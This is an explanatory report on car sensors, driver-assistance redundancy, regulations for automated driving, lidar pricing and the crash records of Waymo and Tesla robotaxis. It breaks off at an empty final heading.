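The IIHS eye-tracking study of parking aids found that drivers came to rely on them somewhat, looking over their shoulders less. That can be sensible, since a camera shows areas a glance can't reach, but it also makes a failed sensor more likely to leave part of the surroundings unwatched. The crash reductions recorded for automatic emergency braking (AEB) already account for any owners who became less careful, so the harm from that must have been smaller than the benefit of the braking.

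Partial automation depends more heavily on the driver's attention, because the driver mainly watches while the system does most of the driving. Suppose the system misses one hazard in 100. A driver who catches 99.99% of those misses would crash once in a million hazards. A driver who catches only 90% would crash once in 1,000, ten times as often as the unaided driver, who crashes once in 10,000. To be at least as safe as driving unaided, the driver has to catch 99% of the system's misses, even though long periods without a miss give drivers little reason to stay alert.

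The two BlueCruise crashes of 2024 show that driver monitoring can fail badly, since the system in each Ford classed a distracted driver as attentive. Two crashes can't show how common such distraction is. In broader data, IIHS and HLDI found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that features such as AEB already prevent. That finding is consistent with reduced attention cancelling out a real benefit, but also with partial automation having little effect on crashes.

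### Switching off or carrying on

A fail-silent system shuts itself down after a fault, while a fail-operational system keeps working. Driver assistance can usually be fail-silent because the driver is ready to take over.

| Problem | What driver assistance can do | What a driverless system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors disagree about an object ahead | Wait for stronger evidence before braking | Allow for a real object, for example by slowing early |
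| Fog or dirt impairs the sensors | Switch off and alert the driver | Recognise the problem and slow down or stop |
| A sensor breaks | Disable the features that use it | Drive on the remaining sensors until it can stop safely |
| A computer crashes | Leave the driving to the driver | Switch to a second computer |
| Power steering fails | Leave the driver to turn the wheel with more effort | Use a second steering motor |

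Weak evidence is a problem for driverless cars as well as for driver assistance, since a driverless car that braked hard for every false echo would endanger the traffic behind it. But a driverless car controls its speed all the time and can respond gently. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), stopping for an object 150 m away takes a deceleration of only 2.1 m/s², while stopping for one 50 m away takes 6.3 m/s², which is close to emergency braking. A driverless car with long-range sensors can therefore start to slow on weak evidence and speed up again if the object turns out to be an overpass. AEB usually acts in the last few seconds, when gentle braking would achieve little.

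After a serious fault, a driverless car has to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a controlled stop. From 25 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² takes about six seconds and 78 m, so a car that stops in its own lane needs only a few more seconds of reliable sensing. But the people killed by the Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia were in or around vehicles that had stopped in traffic lanes. Reaching the hard shoulder is usually safer, but to do that the car must sense the lanes beside and behind it. In the 2022 Mach-E, a single radar covers each rear corner. A driverless car with the same layout could be unable to move safely to the shoulder if the radar on that side failed.

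Using different types of sensors doesn't help if they all depend on one computer or power supply, because a single fault can then shut them all down. The brakes and steering need a second power source for the same reason. Operators also have to treat such faults as routine. If a fault serious enough to end a trip occurred once in 10,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would average one every day.

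### Level 3 cars

SAE Level 3 cars are an intermediate case, since the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. The best-known example was Mercedes's Drive Pilot, which combined cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Mercedes also duplicated the steering, braking and power supply so that the car would remain controllable if one failed while the driver was reading.

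The European Union approves such cars under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The system must keep control until the driver takes over and must stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. Drive Pilot gave drivers ten seconds to take over, according to EVMagz. At 95 km/h, its top speed in Germany, the car covers 264 m in that time. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 87 m, so the car must be able to drive itself for about 350 m after the takeover request. At 130 km/h, the distance would be about 525 m.

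The driver is therefore a backup only for problems that the system recognises well in advance, such as the end of a motorway or a gradual loss of visibility. A car travelling at 95 km/h reaches debris 80 m ahead in three seconds, so the sensors have to detect it and the car has to avoid it without the driver's help, as in a driverless car.

The driver must also stay fit to take over. New UN rules, described below, require the system to keep checking that the driver is awake and correctly seated, according to comments on the draft by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US carmakers' trade association. The Alliance warns that lighting and eyewear can affect the monitoring equipment. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed a stricter test of whether a driver is "suitably engaged" to take control, according to GlobalAutoRegs,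 a site that tracks vehicle rules. The driver would have to be in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately, and looking at any of several relevant areas would count as watching. Requiring a response could reveal the kind of distraction that Ford's gaze monitoring missed in Philadelphia.

Level 3 cars worked only in narrow conditions, according to TechSpot, EVMagz, GTspirit's *2026 Mercedes-Benz S Class* (2026) and heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

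| | Mercedes Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 95 km/h in Germany; 40 mph (64 km/h) in the United States | 60 km/h |
| Where it worked | German motorways; selected highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and behind another vehicle | Motorways with physically separated lanes |
| Price | In the United States, $2,500 a year plus the hardware | €6,000 |
| Status in 2026 | Left out of the revised S-Class | Dropped from the revised 7 Series |

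BMW blamed limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. EVMagz, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reports that Mercedes gave similar reasons and added high costs and technical complexity. Neither company blamed crashes or poor sensors. The cars needed much of the backup hardware of a driverless car, but gave their owners free time only on certain roads and mostly in slow traffic. Both companies are now concentrating on more capable Level 2 systems, in which the driver is again the backup. But WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and testing a driverless S-Class in Abu Dhabi.

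### What the rules require after a sensor failure

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for driverless vehicles that drive within a predefined area or along a predefined route, and for cars that park themselves in suitable car parks. An amendment in force since 24 March 2026 removed the limit on how many self-parking vehicles a manufacturer can have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

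As adopted in 2022, the EU rules require the system to diagnose its own faults and check whether it can still do all the driving. If a fault has little effect on performance, the system only has to respond safely, which may allow the trip to continue. If it can no longer do all the driving, it must stop in "the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², but may brake harder after a severe failure. If the fault affects the brakes or steering, the system must allow for that while stopping. The vehicle may move again only after its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

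The rules also apply when the sensors are working but can't see properly. The system must recognise rain, snow, fog and changes in light, and must stop when conditions go beyond its operational design domain. It must also handle foreseeable critical situations, and the regulation's examples include heavy rain and low sun dazzling the cameras. Tesla's degradation detection has a similar task, but a driver is there to take over if it fails.

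None of these performance requirements prescribes a particular type of sensor for driving. Cameras appear in them only as a way for a remote operator to see inside and around the vehicle. Manufacturers choose the sensors, list them in the application and have to show that the vehicle can handle the failures and conditions above. The requirements don't rule out a camera-only design, but its maker has to explain how the car stops safely when glare or fog affects all its cameras.

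In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules have two versions because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. Regulation 185, the version for approval before sale, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. They have six months to do so from 30 July, the date of the notice from the United Nations (2026).

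The other version is Global Technical Regulation 26. Countries that have signed the underlying agreement, including the United States, are expected to start adopting all or part of the regulation, but they can decline if they explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that China told the forum its national rule builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

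The UN rules distinguish features that need a person ready to take over from features that don't. If a person is needed but doesn't respond, the car must still reach a safe state by itself, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The rules call this state a "mitigated risk condition".

Manufacturers also have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. An amendment proposed shortly before the June vote would require them to describe how the system responds to failures, "including fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems, or removal of automated driving functions" (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). That wording lists redundancy and diversity as possible responses and doesn't require any particular set of sensors. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes the draft as "performance based and technology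 neutral", and a professor quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) also describes the adopted rules as technology neutral.

Rules that don't specify equipment need another way to decide whether a car is safe enough. The UN drafts require a car to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", but rely more on safety cases and monitoring in use than on tests with fixed pass marks. Consumer Reports (2026) and the carmakers' alliance both told NHTSA that this comparison is too hard to measure. Consumer Reports wants objective criteria and independent checks of safety cases. The alliance also wants measurable criteria, but opposes government review before sale in the United States and would rely on manufacturers' own certification.

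The two groups' comments on the draft also have different implications for sensors. The alliance objects to a requirement that the system "shall not cause collisions", partly because any sensor can be blocked. No system can avoid every collision, but the EU rules require manufacturers to plan for blocked sensors as a foreseeable problem. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. Such a test could measure how far away a car detects a pedestrian in fog or glare, whatever sensors it uses. NHTSA has asked Tesla for similar measurements.

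### How much must still work?

A car that only has to stop after a fault needs less backup hardware than one that has to finish the journey. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, a November 2026 study of Level 4 design, compares the two requirements using a hypothetical car with eight sensors and duplicated computers, networks and power supplies. The researchers chose the sensor scores, safety thresholds and costs to demonstrate their method, so the results don't describe any real vehicle.

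They score each sensor from 0 to 1 on several abilities and lower the scores in bad weather. For judging which areas are free to drive through, the scores in fog are 0.3375 for a camera, 0.57 for a lidar and 0.315 for a radar. The study combines them by multiplying what each sensor lacks:

With all three: 1 − 0.6625 × 0.43 × 0.685 ≈ 0.805

Without the lidar: 1 − 0.6625 × 0.685 ≈ 0.546

A car with one sensor of each type would therefore keep about 68% of this ability after losing its lidar. The study's threshold is at least 70% for the car to continue driving but only 50% for a controlled stop, so the fault is acceptable only if the car's policy is to stop. The scores aren't probabilities, and engineers would have to model common-cause failures separately.

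The researchers at first required their eight-sensor car to keep driving after any sensor fault, and it failed the safety check in six cases. The worst case was measuring the relative speed of objects ahead in fog after a radar failure, because cameras and lidar measure speed less well than radar and are more impaired by fog. With the same hardware, the car passed once it was allowed to stop after a camera, lidar or radar failure.

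Most of the hardware was still necessary when the car was allowed to stop. The rear camera was the only component the researchers could remove by itself, and they found no pair they could remove together. Rearranging the sensors gave them more options. The largest saving, about 5.5% of the modelled lifetime cost, came from moving part of the rear lidar's job to the front lidar and removing the rear one.

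The check also covered each direction separately. The original car had enough sensing ability overall after every fault, but in some cases too little of it covered a direction where it was needed.

The cost model leaves out towing, interrupted trips and time off the road, so it understates the cost to a fleet operator of running cars that stop after every sensor failure.

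## Which practical lessons about sensors carry over?

The component costs in that Level 4 study were illustrative, but real prices affect whether a carmaker adds a backup sensor. Lidar used to be too expensive for ordinary cars. At Rivian, an American electric carmaker, it now costs "a few hundred dollars", down from thousands or tens of thousands several years ago, according to Lambert (2026), in *Rivian*. Levin (2025), in *This Upgrade Could Make The Rivian R2 Fully Autonomous*, reported that Rivian's head of autonomy put lidar's price close to that of a forward radar.

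### Prices and volumes

The accounts of RoboSense, a large Chinese lidar manufacturer, show how quickly this happened. The table covers its driver-assistance lidars. The last column is the cost of sales divided by the number of units.

| Year | Units sold | Average price (yuan) | Average cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36,900 | 4,300 | 8,700 |
| 2023 | 243,000 | 3,200 | 3,400 |
| 2024 | 519,800 | 2,600 | 2,200 |
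| 2025 | 609,000 | 1,800 | 1,500 |

In 2022 RoboSense sold its lidars for about half of what they cost to make, so the price understated the cost of the technology. By 2025 it was making a gross profit at a much lower price. A chip shortage had inflated the 2022 cost, but even from 2023 to 2025 the cost fell by more than half, partly because RoboSense replaced processors it had bought from suppliers with its own chips. Buyers also moved to its cheaper models, so the price of any one model fell by less than the average price.

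Lidar prices kept falling in 2026. RoboSense's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports sales of 436,600 driver-assistance lidars, 98% more than a year earlier. Lidars and other products brought in 958 million yuan, nearly half of it from robotics, which implies an average price of roughly 1,100 to 1,200 yuan for a driver-assistance lidar. Averages across all of a company's products are harder to interpret. EVMagz reports that RoboSense's overall average price fell by 52% to 1,336 yuan in the first quarter, but about half of the units were cheap blind-spot sensors or lidars for robot lawnmowers.

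Hesai, another Chinese manufacturer, has a similar average price with far fewer robot lidars. *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成* (刘, 2026) gives Hesai's lidar revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as 978 million yuan, and Hesai's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) gives shipments of 729,673 lidars. The average was therefore about 1,340 yuan ($200) per lidar, and seven in eight of the lidars were for driver assistance. Prices may not keep falling at this rate, since RoboSense's profit margins shrank in early 2026 as demand for AI hardware pushed up component costs.

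Lidar volumes are still small compared with those of older sensors. The PARTS data cover about 11 million American vehicles per model year, and 73% of the 2023 models had blind-spot warning. With two rear radars per car, that feature alone would use about 16 million radars a year. At its third-quarter pace, Hesai would ship about 2.6 million driver-assistance lidars a year worldwide. Cars with ultrasonic sensors carry even more of them than radars, because each covers only a few metres, and Tesla used 12 per car.

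### Lidar in cheaper cars

In 2024, more than ten models priced between 150,000 and 200,000 yuan had RoboSense lidar, according to Gasgoo's *RoboSense sees 47.2% YoY growth in 2024 revenue*. Hesai (2025) announced that its two largest driver-assistance customers would fit lidar to all their 2026 models. By 2026, lidar had reached Chinese cars costing around 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), where a 1,340-yuan sensor adds 1.3% to the price. Hesai has since won an order for Wuling's mass-market models.

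These are suppliers' announcements, and an order can shrink before the cars reach customers. Several carmakers cut their 2026 sales targets, and Hesai's driver-assistance shipments grew by 68% but came in slightly below its own expectations. The spread of lidar is good evidence that carmakers can afford it, but it isn't evidence that lidar prevents crashes, because a carmaker may add a sensor to match a competitor or to prepare for unfinished features.

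Volvo, by contrast, removed lidar from the EX90 and ES90 in November 2025, starting with the 2026 model year. It had at first made the sensor standard on both cars, then optional. Volvo had said that lidar could reduce serious crashes by up to 20%, according to CarExpert's *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes*. In a statement published in Ismail's *Volvo Has Dropped Luminar and Lidar for 2026 Models* (2025), Volvo said that it wanted to reduce its exposure to supply problems and that its supplier, Luminar, had failed to meet its contract. Luminar had sued Volvo after the carmaker made the sensor optional. Luminar had also missed an interest payment, according to Electrek's *Volvo set to ditch LiDAR for 2026 and Luminar is big mad* (2025).

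Volvo also said its cars were very safe "with or without a lidar", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier 20% estimate. Neither statement came with crash data from cars in use, so the decision is better evidence about depending on one struggling supplier than about the value of the sensor.

Some Volvo owners have a lidar that serves no purpose. Volvo abandoned the functions it had planned for the sensor and agreed to pay Norwegian owners 18,000 kroner ($1,900) each, according to AutoTechInsight's *Volvo pays US$1,900 to Norwegian EX90, ES90 owners over lidar drop*. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, so a car can easily outlast a supplier.

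Rivian announced lidar for its $45,000 R2 a month after Volvo dropped the sensor. The company expects lidar to help the car detect distant objects and cope with difficult conditions, to supply training data and eventually to support driverless operation. The R2 went on sale without lidar in June 2026. Employees are due to get the first cars with it in late 2026 and customers in 2027, and InsideEVs reports that Rivian doesn't plan to retrofit earlier cars. A software update can improve how a car uses its sensors but can't add one, so a carmaker that hopes to remove the driver later has to choose the hardware years in advance.

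### Alignment and repairs

A sensor also has to keep pointing in the right direction. For a forward radar, the one-degree error described earlier amounts to about 1.7 m, or half a lane, at 100 m, and to 3.3 m, nearly a whole lane, at the 187 m needed for comfortable braking from 75 mph. If the radar is 10 cm wide, pushing one edge back by less than 2 mm is enough to turn it one degree.

Cars can find some of these errors as they drive. On a straight road, a sign 3 m to the right of the car's path should stay 3 m to the right as the car approaches. If the radar is misaligned by one degree, the sign's measured position drifts sideways by about 1.4 m as the distance shrinks from 100 m to 20 m. Software can average this drift over many signs and posts, calculate the misalignment and correct for it. If the angle is too large to correct, the safe response is to switch off the features that use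 the radar and tell the driver.

This check needs a moving car and enough fixed objects, so it can't confirm that a sensor is aligned before the car leaves the repair shop. After replacing a windscreen, a technician usually has to recalibrate the camera behind it. The technician can do this by placing printed targets at measured positions in front of the car, or by driving on a well-marked road while the software measures the error.

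Bumper repairs can shorten a radar's range without moving the radar. Many radars sit behind painted plastic, and filler or an unsuitable paint can absorb part of the signal. The signal passes through the bumper on the way out and again on the way back, so a repair that absorbs half the power each time leaves only a quarter of the echo. Because echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, the range falls by a factor of ⁴√4 ≈ 1.41, which would reduce a 150 m range to about 106 m. The radar would still track nearby traffic normally, so a driver would have little reason to suspect a fault.

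Repair costs can offset some of the savings from fewer crashes. In the HLDI study, Mazdas with blind-spot warning and rear cross-traffic alert had 4% fewer claims for damage to the insured car. Insurers would save nothing on that type of cover if the extra hardware raised the average cost of the remaining claims by just over 4%, or about $210 on an average claim of $5,000. If one claim in five involved a rear radar, the saving would disappear once replacing and calibrating it added about $1,000 to each of those repairs. Insurers would still benefit from the 13% reduction in claims for injuries to other people.

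### Dirt and ice

Each type of sensor has its own way of detecting that something is covering it, and each can be misled.

| Sensor | Sign that something is covering it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Part of the image stays blurred or unchanged while the car moves | Fog, or an even covering of snow |
| Radar | Fewer echoes than usual from the road and roadside | An open road with little beside it |
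| Ultrasound | The disc vibrates for an unusual length of time after each pulse | Extreme cold, which also affects the vibration |
| Lidar | Some light returns almost at once from the sensor's own window | Dense fog or spray just in front of the car |

A second sensor can help settle such cases. If the radar receives few echoes but the camera shows a row of parked cars, something is probably covering the radar. If the camera shows an empty plain, the radar may be fine.

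When a sensor is blocked, driver assistance can switch off and prompt the driver to clean it, so a false blockage warning is annoying but rarely dangerous. An undetected blockage is worse, as in the Teslas recalled over their door-pillar cameras.

A driverless car can't rely on a passenger to clean its sensors on a motorway. Operators therefore equip sensors with washers, air jets or small wipers, heat them to prevent ice, and clean and inspect the cars at a depot. If a wipe blocks a lidar for one second, a car travelling at 25 m/s covers 25 m without data from that lidar. The car should therefore clean overlapping sensors one at a time, and it needs enough overlap to drive safely using the others.

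### What a driverless fleet can reuse

The parts and suppliers carry over most directly. RoboSense sells its EM4 lidar to both carmakers and robotaxi companies, and says it works with more than 90% of the world's main developers of robotaxis and driverless trucks. Hesai cites an estimate that it had 62% of the robotaxi lidar market in 2025, and it had 43% of the Chinese market for cars' main lidars in September 2026. Both companies' claims can be true, since an operator can buy from both.

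Consumer cars also reveal rare faults sooner. If 600,000 cars with the same lidar each drove for an hour a day, a fault that occurs once in a million hours would appear about every two days. In 1,000 robotaxis that each drove for ten hours a day, the same fault would appear about every 100 days. The robotaxi operator benefits only if somebody diagnoses the faults in consumer cars and passes on the results. Sharing a supplier also adds risk, because a defect in a popular lidar could affect many brands and robotaxi fleets at once.

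Recalls can make such information public, but they give an uneven picture. In the United States, a design fault that leaves the rear-camera screen blank can put a car in breach of the rear-visibility rule and force a recall even if nobody has crashed. Blind-spot radar has no equivalent rule, so recall counts are a poor way to compare how often the two sensors fail.

Durability tests carry over only in part. A private car driven an hour a day takes 12.8 years to accumulate about 4,700 hours of driving, while a robotaxi driven ten hours a day takes about 15 months. Tests for heat, vibration and water are still useful, but a lidar designed for a private car's lifetime could wear out early in a robotaxi, especially if it has moving parts.

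Inspection is where a driverless car needs a new standard, because redundancy can hide a fault. When one of two sensors quietly loses range, the car may drive normally on the other, and nobody finds out until the second one fails. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and inspections take place at intervals of T, then for small values of λT:

Share of time one sensor is faulty ≈ λT / 2

Share of time both are faulty ≈ (λT)² / 3

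The table assumes that each sensor develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, that the faults are independent, and that every inspection finds and repairs them.

| Inspection | One given sensor faulty | Both sensors faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 5% of the time | 0.3% of the time |
| Every day | 0.014% of the time | 0.0000025% of the time |

Inspecting sensors daily instead of yearly reduces the time with one faulty sensor by a factor of 365, and the time with two by a factor of more than 100,000. Faults with a shared cause would make the real improvement smaller. Wiping the sensors and checking the dashboard wouldn't reveal a misaligned radar or a bumper that absorbs its signal, so the inspection has to measure the sensors' range and direction, for example against fixed targets at the depot gate. Private owners don't have such targets, so the same sensors would be harder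 to rely on in their driverless cars.

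## What sensors do driverless cars carry, and what do their records show?

Most robotaxi companies inspect their cars at a depot and fit them with far more sensors than a private car has. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of microphones for its sixth-generation system. The previous generation had 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*.

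Zoox, an Amazon company, builds a robotaxi that has no steering wheel and can drive in either direction. Its brochure, *The robotaxi designed around you* (Zoox, 2025), lists cameras, radars and lidars but not how many of each. The car also has thermal cameras, which form an image from the heat that people and animals give off, according to their maker, FLIR. In China, Baidu announced its RT6 robotaxi in 2022 with 38 sensors, including eight lidars and 12 cameras. Tesla's Cybercab relies on cameras alone, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

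| Car | Cameras | Lidars | Radars | Other sensors | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, fifth generation | 29 | 5 | 6 | Microphones | Over 300 m (lidar) |
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 | 4 | 6 | Microphones | Up to 500 m |
| Zoox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Thermal cameras | Over 150 m |
| Baidu RT6, as announced in 2022 | 12 | 8 | Yes | Ultrasonic sensors | – |
| Tesla Cybercab | Yes | None | None | – | – |

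### Overlap in every direction

Driver assistance systems also use most of these modalities. Most robotaxis combine them all the way round the car, while the 2022 Mach-E had two modalities only at the front. Waymo's cameras, lidars and radars each contribute to a view of the car's whole surroundings, so if one sensor at the back fails, others still cover the same lane.

Zoox places its sensors so that their views overlap. Each corner of the vehicle carries an identical pod with a 270-degree view, according to Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026), so the vehicle's body hides only the remaining quarter. A pedestrian straight ahead is in view of both front pods, and one standing diagonally off the front left corner is in view of all but the rear right pod. If a pod fails, every area is still in view of at least one other pod with the same types of sensor,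 although identical pods can share a design fault.

Robotaxis also need sensors for tasks that driver assistance leaves to the driver. Waymo (2026) says its microphones can often pick up a siren and its direction of travel before the emergency vehicle comes into view. Short-range lidars measure distances that cameras can only estimate, which matters when a cyclist passes close by or someone opens a car door.

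The Cybercab relies only on cameras, as Tesla's private cars do. It has the same weakness in fog and glare but no driver to take over. An operator can make up for weaker sensing by restricting the conditions in which its cars drive (the operational design domain). Tesla at first ended its driverless service in Austin at 11 p.m., which Loynds links to poorer visibility at night. It now offers rides around the clock in every city it serves.

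### Why Waymo needed fewer cameras

Waymo removed 17 sensors between the two generations, 16 of them cameras. It mainly credits a new 17-megapixel image sensor. The sensor has just over twice as many pixels as an 8-megapixel one, so each camera can cover about twice as much of the scene in the same detail. Thirteen such cameras record 221 megapixels in total, about as many as 28 cameras with 8 megapixels each. Waymo also moved more of the processing onto its own chips, and says the new cameras outperform the old ones at a lower total cost.

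The change reduced duplication within one type of sensor but kept all three types. Fortune (2025) reported that Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice-president, still described lidar and radar as "an additional safety net" at a 2025 conference. But each camera now covers more of the scene, so when one fails, the other sensors have a larger gap to fill. Waymo says it kept its "safety-critical redundancies". Checking that would require knowing how much the sensors' coverage overlaps in each direction after each possible failure, as in the Level 4 design study.

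### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's safety data page. The table shows Waymo's comparison of these cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
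|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The 95% figure rests on very few crashes. Waymo's numbers imply three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few, the long-run average for the same distance could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, a reduction of 85% to 99%. Deaths are rarer still. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even Waymo has not driven far enough to measure a change in the death rate precisely.

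The reduction also depends on the type of crash. Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected of human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers. In many of those 88, another driver probably hit the Waymo, and better sensors on the Waymo would do little to prevent that.

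When Waymo announced the start of driverless operation with its sixth-generation cars in February 2026, it had already covered nearly 200 million driverless miles. Earlier cars therefore account for at least two-thirds of the miles in this record, so the results can't yet show whether removing cameras made a difference.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

Waymo calculates crash rates for human drivers from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. These rates exclude motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, so any motorway miles in Waymo's total would bias the comparison in its cars' favour.

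About 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers upward. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes, so if police reports miss some of those too, those comparisons understate Waymo's advantage.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study, reached a similar result with less data. The researchers started with 736 crashes, reported by Waymo, Zoox and other operators, that happened on public roads from 2021 to 2024 with the automation engaged. They judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Sixty-four of these involved a Waymo with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million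 miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The IIHS result amounts to 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo had 4% more crashes than human drivers, but the sample was small. The overall figure also depends on which crashes the researchers judged to be reportable. If they had counted 50% more of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been 53%.

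Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object to Waymo's figures because its cars stay on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo acknowledges that its comparison with human drivers doesn't adjust for the time of day and includes almost no driving in snow. The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars without AEB, so a driverless car can beat that average and still do worse than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average measures their effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover.

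Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A crash in an empty car can't hurt anyone inside it, so these miles lower the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. But this probably explains only a small part of the reduction in injuries, because crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%, and an airbag can deploy whether or not the car has a passenger.

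In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who had written that "we don't yet know" whether robotaxi trips are more or less likely to end in a crash than human-driven trips. The IIHS study has since answered much of that question for Waymo. It remains open for the other companies because, according to IIHS, only Waymo volunteers the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate.

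### Tesla's driverless record

Tesla's driverless mileage is less than 1% of Waymo's. Tesla launched its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car (Bloomberg, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026) and began removing the monitors in January 2026. By the end of September, its cars had driven nearly 3.2 million km (2 million miles) with no one supervising from inside (苏, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, 2026).

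*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter sharply critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the company's reports to NHTSA up to September 2026. Nineteen happened with a monitor on board and 24 without one. Dividing those 24 crashes by 2 million miles gives 12 per million miles, more than nine times the rate IIHS found for Waymo. But IIHS counted only crashes that people would normally report to the police, while Tesla's reports include slow contact with poles and rubbish containers, and a collision with an SUV at 0.4 mph.

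Earlier comparisons with human drivers had a similar flaw. Fortune (2026) compared Tesla's 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles with a human average of one crash every 500,000 miles, and concluded that the robotaxis crashed eight times as often. That average counts each crash once, though many involve two or more vehicles. Waymo's data page gives the national rate per vehicle, about 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have been in 2.6 crashes over 800,000 miles, about a fifth of Tesla's 14. If only half of the 14 were serious enough for a police report, Tesla's rate would be less than three times the human one. The robotaxis also had monitors who could intervene, so the unsupervised rate might have been higher.

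Comparing injury crashes would be better, but Tesla has driven too few miles. At Waymo's rate, a fleet would have one or two injury crashes in 2 million miles, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly. Human drivers in Waymo's areas would average only 0.4 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so having none would be only weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers.

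One of the reported injuries came from a pothole. In September 2026 a driverless Model Y in Dallas drove over it at about 29 mph near a work zone, and one of the two riders reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Lidar might have helped because it can measure a hole's depth, although cameras can detect many potholes too.

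By mid-November NHTSA had recorded eight crashes involving Cybercabs. Four of the cars were driverless and operating in Austin, while the other four had steering wheels, pedals and a human supervisor. Combining the two groups would hide how often the supervisors prevented a crash.

Some robotaxis also had a remote driver. Motorhead found five crashes in which a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely, and in four of them the car had already stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Tesla nevertheless reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but a successful takeover wouldn't have produced a crash report. According to Motorhead, none of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time of a crash.

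Tesla's early reports also left out what happened. In February 2026, EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* reported that Tesla was the only operator to black out every crash description. More recent descriptions, including the one from Dallas, are public and help in checking Tesla's own summaries. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reported that Tesla's head of AI software blamed other road users for hitting stationary robotaxis. But the later reports include a Cybercab that drove across a pavement and off the kerb at 3 mph.

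### The Cybercab audit query

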